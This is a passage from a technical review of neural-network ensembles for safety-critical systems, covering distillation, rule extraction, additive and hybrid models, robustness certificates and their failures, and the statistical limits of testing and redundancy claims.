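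| City sounds | 18.0% | 18.7% |

Except in the third row, the students were only slightly closer to the teacher than the best control was, or no closer. On all five tasks, a control whose "teacher" contained no information had the highest accuracy. Much of the benefit of distillation in these experiments may therefore come from discouraging overconfident answers.

Where students clearly became more like their teachers, they copied mistakes more than correct answers. With the altered photographs, agreement rose by about 12 percentage points over the best control on inputs the teacher got wrong, and by far less on inputs it got right. Part of this imbalance is probably unavoidable, because a control that is usually right already agrees with most of the teacher's correct answers, which leaves less room for improvement.

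Mason-Williams and colleagues regard the mistakes a student copies from its teacher as a safety risk, and they are one if the student is deployed. But an engineer who studies the student to learn about the teacher needs it to make the same mistakes, because a student that corrects them is a less faithful explanation of the teacher, even though it is a better replacement.

*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that developers should report the losses that matter for the intended use, and not treat a similar score as enough evidence of success. For a safety engineer, those losses might include the warnings that came from disagreement between members.

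### Turning an ensemble into rules

A neural network trained to copy the ensemble is about as hard to explain as the ensemble itself. To make the answers easier to explain, the copy has to be a simpler kind of model, such as a decision tree or a list of if-then rules. In 2003, Zhou and others published a method for extracting rules from ensembles of neural networks. It generates many inputs, records the ensemble's answer to each, and looks for rules that reproduce those answers.

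This treats the ensemble as a black box, so it works for any kind of member. But accurate rules may be too long to read. For the ensemble with eleven members, a decision tree that exactly reproduces the majority vote needs at least 924 leaves, because each of the 462 inputs with exactly six features present needs its own yes leaf, and each of the 462 inputs with exactly five needs its own no leaf.

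Smaller trees can take a majority of only some of the features. If all combinations of features are equally common, they match the ensemble this often:

| Features the tree reads | Leaves | Inputs on which it matches the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 75% |
| 7 | 70 | 81% |
| 9 | 252 | 88% |
| 11 | 924 | 100% |

The tree with 20 leaves is easy to read but disagrees with the ensemble on a quarter of the inputs. The exact tree is too large for most people to follow. A different kind of description can be both readable and exact, since a single rule of the form "at least six of these eleven" reproduces the ensemble. Nobody knows in advance whether a real ensemble has such a short description.

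A set of rules that closely matches an ensemble can still miss what a safety engineer needs to know. Suppose the ensemble is wrong on 1% of inputs and the rules match it on 97%. The 3% on which they differ could include every input that the ensemble gets wrong, so the engineer might read all the rules, find no dangerous ones, and still know nothing about the ensemble's errors.

The engineer can avoid this problem by controlling the machine with the rules instead of the ensemble. The rules then explain how the machine is controlled, whether or not they match the ensemble. They may be less accurate than the ensemble, and they need their own tests and safety argument.

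### One network for each feature

Engineers can instead design a model so that they know from the beginning what each part is for. A neural additive model has a separate network for each input feature. It adds their outputs to a constant b:

f(x) = b + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_n(x_n)

Each network in an additive model takes a single number as input, so an engineer can plot its entire function as a curve. These curves and the constant added to them describe the whole model exactly. In the earlier engine example, two fault-detection rules had the same test score, one based on a late pressure peak and the other on a low one. With an additive model, the engineer could see from the curve for peak height whether the model relies on a low peak.

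The disadvantage is that the model cannot represent features that matter only in combination. For example, it could not represent a rule that a pressure peak is normal if it comes early at high speed or late at low speed, and a fault otherwise.

| Speed | Peak | Correct answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Early | no fault | s_high + t_early |
| Low | Late | no fault | s_low + t_late |
| High | Late | fault | s_high + t_late |
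| Low | Early | fault | s_low + t_early |

The scores of the two faults have the same sum as the scores of the two healthy cases, so no threshold can have both faults above it and both healthy cases below it. The best additive model therefore classifies only three of the four combinations correctly, which is 75% accuracy if all four are equally common. A network that takes both features as input could classify all four correctly.

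The engineer could add a network for this pair of features and plot its output as a surface. But 20 features form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and a function of three features is hard to plot. How much accuracy an additive model loses therefore depends on how many combinations of features matter in the task.

An additive model also lacks the redundancy of an ensemble. Each of its networks computes a different part of the prediction, so if one is wrong, the others cannot outvote it.

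### Networks with separate jobs

A modular network divides a task among several networks, each of which can use many features. Hinton and colleagues designed a system of this kind for 100 million photographs with 15,000 labels. Their main network had taken about six months to train, so training a full ensemble would have taken years. They instead added small specialist networks for groups of labels that the main network often predicted together, such as types of bridge or models of car.

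Each specialist started with the main network's weights. Half of its training images came from its own group of classes and half from the rest of the collection. It treated all classes outside its group as a single class. The main network handled the classes that had no specialist and determined which specialists to use for each image.

The specialists were meant to improve accuracy with little extra training, not to make the system easier to explain. An engineer would know that one specialist distinguishes types of bridge, but not how. It might rely on the shape of the bridge or on the scenery that usually surrounds it. If the main network mistakes a bridge for something else, the system may never use the bridge specialist. Because all the specialists began with the main network's weights, they may also share some of its weaknesses.

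So a network given a job in advance may not learn to do it, because training determines what function it has. In an additive model, we can check what each part learned because the parts are simple enough to plot, but a large module needs the same analysis as any other network.

### Networks that start from rules

*Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems* takes a different approach. Kurd, Kelly and Austin propose hybrid networks whose structure represents rules written by experts. Development proceeds in five steps:

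1. Experts write down what they know as rules, and engineers look for rules that could cause a hazard.
2. An algorithm translates the rules into units and weights.
3. Training adjusts the weights and may add units for new rules.
4. Another algorithm translates the network back into rules. The engineers check these for hazards, correct them or provide more training data, and repeat the process if necessary.
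5. The engineers set limits on how the rules may change, and the network can continue to learn within those limits while in use.

A single unit can represent a rule as a set of weights. Suppose A means that the pressure peak is late and B means that the temperature is high. The unit gives each feature a weight of 4 and adds a constant of −6. It then passes the total through the function 1/(1 + e^−x), as in the early networks that Sharkey and Sharkey describe.

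| Features present | Output with weights 4 and 4 | Output after training changes B's weight to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| A only | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| B only | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| A and B | 0.88 | 0.99 |

If an output above 0.5 counts as a yes, the unit starts with the rule "A and B", which training changes to "B". An engineer can read this change from three numbers and decide whether it is dangerous to report a fault whenever the temperature is high.

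This comes close to the kind of analysis that Kurd and Kelly found missing in ensembles, because engineers can inspect the network's function as well as its outputs on a test set. They do not need a complete set of rules, since the criterion of correct mapping allows a partial function if its hazards are controlled.

The approach works best if experts can describe the task using features they understand, such as pressure and temperature. The more training changes the network, the more its safety depends on extracting its rules accurately. Kurd, Kelly and Austin acknowledge a trade-off between safety and performance but do not measure it. They cite earlier work in which hybrid networks generalised better than many purely rule-based methods, but this does not show how much accuracy an engineer would lose by replacing an ensemble with a hybrid network.

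### Training classifiers to disagree so that a person can choose

An ensemble can also provide a set of candidate models from which a person selects one. The online post *Different way classifiers can be diverse* considers how to produce such candidates for distinguishing photographs of lions from photographs of huskies. A classifier could use the animal's colour, the shape of its nose or the ground it stands on, since the huskies are often on snow and the lions on dirt. All these rules might work on the training images, but someone who wants a model to recognise the animals should reject the one that relies on the ground.

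The post discusses several ways of obtaining different rules:

- Engineers can train classifiers from different random starts. The post predicts that most of them would end up using colour.
- They can penalise classifiers for having similar weights. But two classifiers with very different weights may still both use colour.
- They can add a varied collection of unlabelled animal pictures, and train the classifiers to agree on lions and huskies but give unrelated answers on the new pictures.

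The post describes the use of unlabelled pictures as promising. It also discusses using every conceivable image, but says this is not feasible. These are proposals, and the post reports no experiments and gives no figures for lost accuracy. The 100 versions of BERT partly support the post's doubts about random starts, since they relied on word overlap to different degrees but none had learnt the general rule.

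In the engine example, an engineer could reject a candidate that uses the "low" rule after seeing one healthy cycle with a low peak at the normal time. Three examples would reduce eight candidates to one if each example ruled out half of the remaining candidates.

Rewarding disagreement harmed large classifiers in experiments by Abe and colleagues, which averaged the members' outputs. It may do less harm here, because the engineer discards the candidates that give wrong answers. But a classifier can satisfy a measure of disagreement without learning a useful new rule. For example, a commenter on the post suggests that if the measure compares how classifiers rank the images, a new classifier could use the same rule as an old one and reverse the order within each class.

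To choose between the candidates, the engineer also needs inputs on which they give different outputs, such as that healthy cycle. The chosen candidate is then used alone, so no other members can outvote its mistakes.

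## Can the ensemble's behaviour be proved without reading its members?

An engineer who keeps the whole ensemble can try to prove mathematically that its final output has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Such a proof is called a certificate. Much of the research aims to prove that a small change to an input does not change the predicted class.

### What a certificate covers

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, define this property precisely. Let N(v) be the list of scores that a network gives to the classes for an input v. The output is robust for a distance ε if

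for every u with ‖v − u‖ ≤ ε, the class with the highest score in N(u) is also the class with the highest score in N(v)

Here ‖v − u‖ is the ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If two engine readings each change by 0.1, the input moves by about 0.14.

A certificate guarantees that no nearby input changes the model's answer, whereas a test of a million nearby inputs could still miss one that does. Each certificate applies only to one input and its surroundings, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the model is right and has a certificate. No useful classifier can have a certificate for every input, because an input close to the boundary between two classes has neighbours on the other side.

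### Searching a region

Many modern networks use ReLU units, which output their total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we know which units have a positive total, the scores are just weighted sums of the inputs plus constants. An exact search uses this in three steps:

1. It lists the possible combinations of "on" and "off" units.
2. For each combination, it writes down the linear inequalities that an input must satisfy to produce it.
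3. It looks for an input in the region that satisfies them and gives another class the highest score. If no combination allows one, the property holds.

With n units that could be on or off, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations. Bound propagation avoids listing them by calculating a range for each unit, layer by layer. For example, let an input x lie between −1 and 1, and let the predicted class lead the other class by

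1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the lead is at least 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. This bound proves nothing, although the lead never actually falls below 0.5, because the two units are never positive together. A verifier, the program that searches for the proof, can improve the bound in two ways:

- It can split the region at x = 0. One unit is always 0 in each half, so the lead is at least 0.5 in both. Repeating such splits where necessary is called branch and bound.
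- It can use sloping lines as bounds. ReLU(x) is at most (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1 for every x, which again gives a lead of at least 0.5.

Exact verification can still take an extremely long time. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites the 2017 paper by Katz and others on the verifier Reluplex for the result that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Strictly, that result applies to finding a counterexample rather than to proving that none exists.

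A small construction shows why the search is hard. Take m logical conditions such as "A or B or not C", and represent each statement by a number between 0 and 1. ReLU units can then calculate two things:

- The value of this condition is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)). If the numbers are all 0 or 1, it equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not.
- The penalty for the number a is a − ReLU(2a − 1), which is 0 only if a is exactly 0 or 1.

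The network adds up the values and subtracts the penalties. The total reaches m only if every number is 0 or 1 and all the conditions hold. Proving that the total always stays below m therefore means proving that no combination of true and false satisfies all the conditions, and no known method does this quickly in every case.

This is the worst case, and an annual competition tests what verifiers can do in practice. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers seven tools and 25 sets of problems. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit, and the limits for one set could total at most six hours. A set of 100 problems could therefore allow 3.6 minutes for each. At that rate, 10,000 test images could take up to 25 days.

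The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines sloping bounds with branch and bound. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points and a wrong result lost 150, so the scoring strongly favoured leaving a problem unsolved over risking a wrong result. The organisers scaled the points so that the best tool on each set of problems received 100, even if it left some problems unsolved. Kaulen and colleagues still describe the verification of neural networks as an open problem.

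### The ensemble as one wider network

A verifier can treat an averaging ensemble as one larger network, using the conversion described earlier with a final layer that averages the members' scores. Mangal and colleagues describe several methods that certify ensembles in this way. The verifier needs every member's weights, but nobody has to interpret them.

Combining the members can greatly increase the work of a proof, as it can for explanations. If five members each have 20 units that could be on or off, there could be 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Many of these may be impossible, because all the members receive the same input. If only one reading varies and each member has a single hidden layer, each of the 100 units switches at most once, which leaves no more than 101 combinations. The shared input helps much less in ruling out combinations when hundreds of readings can vary.

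It takes less computation to find a lower bound for each member's lead and average the bounds. If the right class leads by at least 0.6 in member A, 0.5 in B and −0.2 in C throughout the region, it leads by at least 0.3 in the ensemble. The ensemble then has a certificate even though C does not. The average may be lower than the ensemble's actual smallest lead, because the members' smallest leads may occur at different inputs.

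*Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) presents RobBoost, a method that chooses the members' weights in the average to improve a bound on how far the ensemble scores the right class above the others. Ensembles of three to five networks could be certified to choose the right class on significantly more test images than a single member could. When five members had the same design and were similarly robust, the best weights were close to one fifth each, so the method offered little advantage over a plain average.

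### Counting certified members

If more than half of an ensemble's members are certified to output the same class throughout a region of inputs, a majority vote also outputs that class throughout the region. At every input in the region, the certified members all vote for that class, and they form a majority.

Mangal and colleagues prove a more general rule. The vote has a certificate if the leading class has more certified votes than any rival would have with all the uncertified votes added to its own. Suppose that, of nine members, four have certificates for class A, two for B and two for C, and one has none. B and C can each reach at most three votes, so A wins throughout the region without a certified majority.

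Neither rule gives much credit for diversity. Let an input x range from 0 to 1, and let three members fail on different parts of this range:

| Member | Wrong when x is | Certificate for the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| A | between 0.1 and 0.2 | no |
| B | between 0.5 and 0.6 | no |
| C | between 0.8 and 0.9 | no |
| Majority vote | never | yes, but only from a joint analysis |

At least two members are right at every point, so the vote is always right. But none of the three is certified individually, so a rule that counts certified members can't certify the vote. The same rule would certify the vote if A and B never failed and C always did, even though the members' average error rate would then be 33% instead of 10%. Separate proofs for each member therefore don't account for the main benefit of an ensemble whose members fail on different inputs.

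*Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) therefore treats the majority rule as a lower limit on an ensemble's robustness. It also considers ensembles that require all members to agree, as the two programs for the Airbus A310's flaps had to. If one member is certified to give the right answer throughout a region, the ensemble can't give a wrong answer there, although it may give no answer. This rule also underestimates the ensemble's robustness, especially when the members' weak points are in different places.

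Splitting the region can recover some of the benefit. In the example, B and C have certificates for x from 0 to 0.3, A and C from 0.3 to 0.7, and A and B from 0.7 to 1. Two of the three members therefore have certificates in each part, which proves the majority vote over the whole range. But with 20 readings, dividing each range into three would produce about 3.5 billion parts.

The members' certificates also have to overlap for the vote to be certified. Mangal and colleagues imagine three members, each correct and certified on 50 of 100 test inputs. If exactly two members are certified on each of the first 75 inputs, the vote is certified on all 75. But if each member were certified on a separate set of 33 inputs, the vote would be certified on none. In their initial experiments with real data, they found it difficult to balance similarity and diversity among the members.

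### How sensitive the average is

Another kind of certificate uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a model's scores can change. If each score changes by at most L per unit of distance the input moves, the gap between two scores changes by at most 2L per unit. A class that leads by m therefore stays ahead for any move shorter than m/(2L). This check takes milliseconds per input, and Murray (2026) reports in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that recent work has applied it to models with billions of parameters.

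Petrov, Eiras and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying Ensembles*, use a refined version that also considers the direction of the change. They prove that an averaging ensemble can have a certificate for every change that any of its members can withstand, and for others too, though this gain shrinks as the members become more robust. They also prove that an ensemble of robust members may have no certificate.

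Disagreement between members can cause this. If one member gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, each has a lead of 0.8. With L = 1, each member's answer is safe for moves shorter than 0.4. Their average gives both classes 0.5, so the ensemble has no lead and even a tiny change to the input can decide its answer.

If the members agree on the class, the simple Lipschitz check cannot fail in this way. Suppose the check shows that every member's answer is safe up to a distance R. Each member then has a lead of at least 2R times its own Lipschitz constant. The ensemble's lead is the average of these leads, and its Lipschitz constant is at most the average of theirs. The ensemble's answer is therefore also safe up to R.

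Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, derive a condition that shows which kind of diversity helps. The gradient of a member's lead points in the direction of change that increases the lead fastest, and its length is the rate of increase. With equal weights, the ensemble's answer is safe up to a distance r if, for every rival class,

length of the average gradient ≤ (average lead)/r − βr

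where β limits how quickly the gradients change as the input moves. For two members with leads of 0.5, gradients of length 1 and β = 0, the safe distance depends on the angle between the gradients:

| Directions of the two gradients | Length of the average | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 | 0.5 |
| At right angles | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Opposite | 0 | unlimited |

In the last case, any change that reduces one member's lead increases the other's by the same amount. The members can still agree completely on the answer for the original input.

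Yang and colleagues say that diverse gradients and large leads are both necessary and sufficient for a robust ensemble. But their necessary condition has +βr where the sufficient one has −βr, so the two match exactly only for linear models. In ordinary networks, β is so large that the sufficient condition certifies almost no distance.

### Adding noise to the input

Randomised smoothing makes a model less sensitive by adding random noise to the input many times and taking the most common answer. If the noise in each reading has standard deviation σ, and the model gives the leading class with probability p, the smoothed answer is safe up to a distance of at least

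R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative probability. With σ = 0.25, the distance is 0.21 if p is 80% and 0.32 if p is 90%.

*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) explains why ensembles suit this method. Noise makes each member's lead vary, and averaging reduces this variance according to the formula given earlier for correlated errors. With ten members and a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls to 55% of a single member's. If there are two classes and the lead follows a bell curve, the safe distance is then 35% larger than a single member's, and adding more members could never make it more than 41% larger.

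In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ensembles of three to ten networks had an average safe distance 5% to 21% larger than that of their strongest member. Networks that differed only in their random seed were diverse enough to produce this gain. Such networks often fail on the same inputs, but the method only requires that they react differently to noise.

Yang and colleagues measured certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 1.5. A single smoothed network reached 21.9%, and a plain average of three such networks reached 24.2%. Training the ensemble to have diverse gradients and large confidence margins raised this to 30.3%, which still left about seven in ten test images without a certificate for the right class.

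These certificates rely on sampling, so each has a small chance of being false. If an engineer accepts a chance of one in a thousand, 10,000 certificates could include about ten false ones. Each certificate also takes thousands of runs of the whole ensemble. Horváth and colleagues reduced the average time by a factor of up to 55 by stopping early on easy inputs. The proof applies only to the smoothed model, so the machine must also use the noisy procedure.

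### Certificates against wrong labels

A certificate can also cover changes to the training data. One method divides the data into separate parts and trains one member on each, so a wrong label can affect only one member. The division must not depend on the labels. If eleven members vote nine to two, three wrong labels can at worst change the vote to six to five, so they cannot change the result.

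This calculation assumes that one changed label is enough to change a member's answer. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead uses each member's internal mathematics to calculate how many changed labels it can withstand. If an attacker in the example must change at least five labels to change any one member's answer, changing the four votes that would reverse the result takes at least 20, so the ensemble is safe from any 19.

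The stronger proof works with fewer members, each trained on more data. On CIFAR-10, ten members withstood up to 26.5% more changed labels in the median case than 1,000 members did under the older calculation. The gain comes from white-box evidence, but the method only takes a number from each member and doesn't explain what the member has learnt.

The main results apply to infinitely wide networks, which are mathematically simpler than real ones. For networks of ordinary width, Mohgaonkar and colleagues have to use a method with looser bounds. Their certificates guarantee that the ensemble gives the same answer as it would with correct labels, provided the data contains no more wrong labels than the certificate allows, but that answer could still be incorrect.

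### When members' certificates do not carry over

A cascade tries its members in order and uses the first one that has a certificate for the current input, together with that certificate. If no member has one, it uses the last member's answer. Earlier researchers had reported that cascades increased certified accuracy, but Mangal and colleagues proved that a cascade's certificates can be false even when every member's certificates are true.

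An example with two members and a distance of 1 shows the problem. The first member outputs "fault" for any reading above 0, so its "fault" output is certified only for readings above 1. The second outputs "no fault" for any reading below 10.

| Reading | First member | Second member | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | fault, no certificate | no fault, certified | no fault, certified |
| 1.2 | fault, certified | no fault, certified | fault, certified |

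The two readings are only 0.7 apart, but the cascade gives them different answers and marks both as certified. Moving from one reading to the other changes which member decides, and no member's certificate covers that switch.

Mangal and colleagues attacked existing cascades by searching for such inputs. These are four of their 15 comparisons, where the allowed change is a limit on each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1:

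| Images and allowed change | Best single network, certified accuracy | Cascade, claimed certified accuracy | Cascade, accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.1 | 95.5% | 96.3% | 11.2% |
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | 58.0% | 65.5% | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 2/255 | 52.7% | 64.9% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 8/255 | 20.6% | 28.3% | 23.8% |

They write that the cascades' accuracy under attack was almost always below the best single network's certified accuracy, but their figures show this in only seven of the 15 comparisons, all with handwritten digits. The photograph cascades did better, but the attack may have missed some counterexamples, so the last column is only an upper limit on their true robustness.

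### From proofs to running code

Even a correct proof can fail in use if the software does not match it. Tobler and colleagues found errors in a program that issues Lipschitz certificates. They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of a network and doubled those in the next, which hardly affects the network's true sensitivity. The program then calculated a Lipschitz constant that was far too small. It reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% on 10,000 handwritten digits, but the team found counterexamples for 8,682 of the digits it had certified.

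They responded by writing a new certifier and proving that its code meets its specification. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, but the networks it certifies normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart. If a program adds 1,000,000 to 0.123 and to 0.150, then subtracts 1,000,000 from each sum, both results are 0.125.

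Murray used this effect to refute certificates from the new program. For three ordinary networks, he found false certificates only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. His search found none for ordinary test images at the distances researchers normally use. He then added large constants inside the networks and subtracted their effect in the final layer. In exact arithmetic, the changes almost cancel, and the certificates stay the same.

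The altered digit network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%. But 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false, as were 204 for a network that classifies clothing and 370 for one trained on CIFAR-10. These counts are minimums because the search could have missed other false certificates. An engineer who obtains an ensemble's members from outside sources should therefore not rely on certificates that ignore rounding.

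Murray therefore calculates how far rounding could move the scores anywhere in the region, and requires a lead large enough to cover that movement too. The new check rejected every certificate he had refuted and lowered certified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10, where the drop was larger. He proved the theory with a program that checks proofs, but the certifier he tested is separate, unverified code. For an ensemble, the calculation would also have to include the rounding in the step that combines the members' outputs.

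### Properties that someone has to write down

A certificate covers only the property that its users chose. A model that always reports "no fault" has a robustness certificate for every input and every distance, but it misses every fault. In the earlier engine example, a network that relies on a low pressure peak could be certified against small changes to every healthy test cycle. If the sensor drifts further than the certified distance, the network may still report a fault on all of those healthy cycles.

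Verifiers can also check other properties that can be expressed in terms of inputs and outputs. For example, an engineer could ask for a proof that an ensemble reports late injection whenever the pressure peak is late by more than a stated amount, whatever the other readings are within their permitted ranges. Such a proof would come much closer to what Kurd and Kelly wanted, because it would cover a whole hazard instead of only the inputs near individual test examples.

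Such a property is much harder to state for a camera that has to detect people. Nobody can write a formula that picks out every possible photograph of a person, so engineers usually have to limit the property to small changes to photographs they already have.

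## What can test results and assurance standards support?

If engineers cannot describe an ensemble's members or prove that its output is safe, they have to rely on tests. A test without failures supports an upper limit on the error rate, and this limit is high when the test set is small.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose a model is wrong on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in use, and engineers test it on n examples drawn independently from those inputs. It makes no mistakes with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

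(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.

| Upper limit on the error rate | Examples needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

A limit of 1% on the error rate means that a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the error rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe before the test.

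### The diesel-engine ensembles

The two diesel-engine ensembles made no errors on test sets of 314 and 100 examples. If all 414 examples were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate would be 0.7%. But Sharkey and Sharkey chose the members because their failures did not coincide on the first test set, so an ensemble had to be error-free on that set to be chosen.

Suppose engineers have 1,000 candidate ensembles, each with a true error rate of 1%. On average, about 43 of them would make no errors on a test of 314 examples by luck. An engineer who picks one of these 43 still has an ensemble with a true error rate of 1%, despite its perfect test result.

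Only the second test set provides uncontaminated evidence. It had 100 examples and no failures, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 2.95%. One failure would have raised that limit to 4.7%.

Sharkey and Sharkey describe the result as an improvement of 1.67 percentage points over the average pressure network, which was right on 98.33% of the first test set. The second test set is too small to confirm that improvement. A single network with an error rate of 1.67% would get all 100 examples right about 19% of the time, and one with an error rate of 0.6%, like the best pressure network, would do so about 55% of the time. Putting the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate below 1.67% would take 178 examples without an error.

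The ensembles may well be better than their members, since the correlations between the members' failures are low. A direct comparison on the second test set would have helped, but the Sharkeys give the members' separate scores only for the first.

If a monitor checked every engine cycle, at 100 cycles a minute, an error rate at the 3% limit would produce about 180 wrong diagnoses an hour. To support a claim of fewer than one an hour, the team would have needed to test about 18,000 examples without an error.

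### Failures too rare to test for

For a system that runs continuously, engineers usually state the requirement as a number of failures per hour. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of no failures in t hours is e^(−λt), and the 95% upper confidence limit on λ after t failure-free hours is about 3/t.

The most frequently quoted requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They do not think this excessive, because in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that only just met the requirement would still have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure. But a test to support the requirement at 95% confidence would need three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years, or more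 than three centuries with 1,000 copies running at once.

Littlewood and Strigini prefer to calculate how long the system is likely to keep working. In a simple version of their formula, the chance of a further t hours without failure, after t₀ clean hours of testing, is

(b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t)

where b expresses what the engineers knew beforehand, as if it were extra hours of clean running. With no earlier knowledge, b is 0. After 1,000 clean hours, the system then has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000.

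The same formula shows that a short test adds little confidence. For an even chance of a million hours without failure after a 1,000-hour test, b must be 999,000, which means that engineers must have been almost as confident before the test as they want to be after it.

Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long engineers would have to wait to see a failure. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the first failure would take 114 years to appear even if engineers tested 10,000 copies at once.

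They find an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can process them quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs more than a million years of testing, while one that receives a single input a day needs about 16 months. Networks can also process stored examples quickly, but collecting the examples and determining the right answer to each often takes much longer than running the network.

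Correcting the faults that testing finds does not solve the problem either, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later correction helps less. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system in which engineers corrected 130 faults. Between the 40th fault and the 130th, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold.

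Each correction could also introduce a new fault. This is a particular problem for neural networks, because engineers usually correct them with further training, which can change every weight. The retrained network computes a different function, so the old network's test results do not automatically apply to it.

### Whether the test resembles real use

The calculations so far assume that the test set has the same mix of inputs as the model receives in use. Suppose a model is wrong on 0.1% of ordinary inputs and 20% of unusual ones. If 1% of the test inputs are unusual, its measured error rate will be about 0.3%. If 10% of the inputs in use are unusual, its actual error rate will be about 2.1%, seven times as high. A larger test set with the same mix would give a more precise estimate of the 0.3% rate, but not of the error rate in use.

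Littlewood and Strigini point out that a product's reliability is always specific to a particular environment. For example, the image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained did far worse on pixelated photographs than on ordinary ones. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote, engineers had no way to convert a result from one environment to another.

The examples must also be independent. Ten thousand consecutive engine cycles from one voyage may be nearly identical, in which case they contain little more information than a few.

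The errors that are dangerous can also change during use. In *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues discuss a camera system that guides an aircraft to a runway. During the approach, the worst mistake is to identify a motorway as a runway. Close to the ground, the worst mistake is to miss an obstacle, and it hardly matters whether the system correctly identifies the obstacle as a car or a fire engine. A test of such a system needs a separate limit for each dangerous kind of error, and enough examples to show whether the system stays within that limit.

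Some of those examples are too dangerous to collect in flight, so Forsberg and colleagues expect that engineers will need artificial images. These must be realistic for every sensor and type of weather, which is itself difficult to achieve.

### Can engineers take credit for redundancy?

Because direct tests cannot support very low failure rates, engineers would like to calculate them from the failure rates of the separate members. Suppose two channels each fail once in a thousand uses, and a failure is dangerous only if both fail. With failure rate p and error correlation r, they fail together with probability

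p² + r·p(1 − p)

| Error correlation r | The two channels fail together |
|---|---|
| 0 | once in 1,000,000 uses |
| 0.001 | once in about 500,000 |
| 0.01 | once in about 91,000 |
| 0.1 | once in about 9,900 |
| 0.5 | once in about 2,000 |
| 1 | once in 1,000 |

If two channels each fail once in a thousand uses, a correlation of 0.05 between their failures would make them fail together 51 times as often as independent channels, and a correlation of 0.1 about a hundred times as often. The more reliable the channels are, the closer the correlation has to be to zero to keep joint failures near the independent rate. Even the low correlations between the diesel-engine networks with different sensors might not be low enough.

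A small test cannot measure correlations this precisely. If two members never fail together on 100 examples, the upper limit on their joint failure rate is about 3%. Two members cannot fail together more often than either fails alone, so this limit adds nothing for members with error rates below 3%.

Butler and Finelli consider three programs that each fail once in a million runs and run once a second. If the programs fail independently, the probability that a vote among them fails in a given hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, the probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

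Butler and Finelli then ask whether a long test could justify assuming that programs fail independently. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two programs fail together once in ten million hours, about a thousand times as often as independence would predict. A 100-year test would still have about a 92% chance of finding no joint failures, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent. Butler and Finelli therefore argue that experiments can refute independence in fairly unreliable systems but cannot establish it in extremely reliable ones.

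Engineers assume that random hardware failures are independent because they can put each computer in its own case, give it its own power supply and isolate it electrically from the others. Running three copies of the same network on three such computers gives good protection against a damaged chip but none against a mistake that the network learnt in training, because all three copies will make it.

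Diverse members can share fewer learnt mistakes, but they lack the physical separation that would justify multiplying their failure rates as if they failed independently. The safest approach is to test the ensemble as a single system and claim only what that test supports. Diversity may help the ensemble pass, but it does not reduce the number of test examples needed to show that the failure rate is below a given limit.

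Diversity may still be worth paying for. Madahar and Ashmore (2019), in *Rethinking Diversity in the Context of Autonomous Systems*, argue that machine learning can make diverse software cheaper to produce, and that diversity may be more useful where nobody can specify the required behaviour exactly. They also consider using different networks in different vehicles across a fleet. An unexpected situation may then be less likely to make all the vehicles fail at once, even if the average vehicle is no safer.

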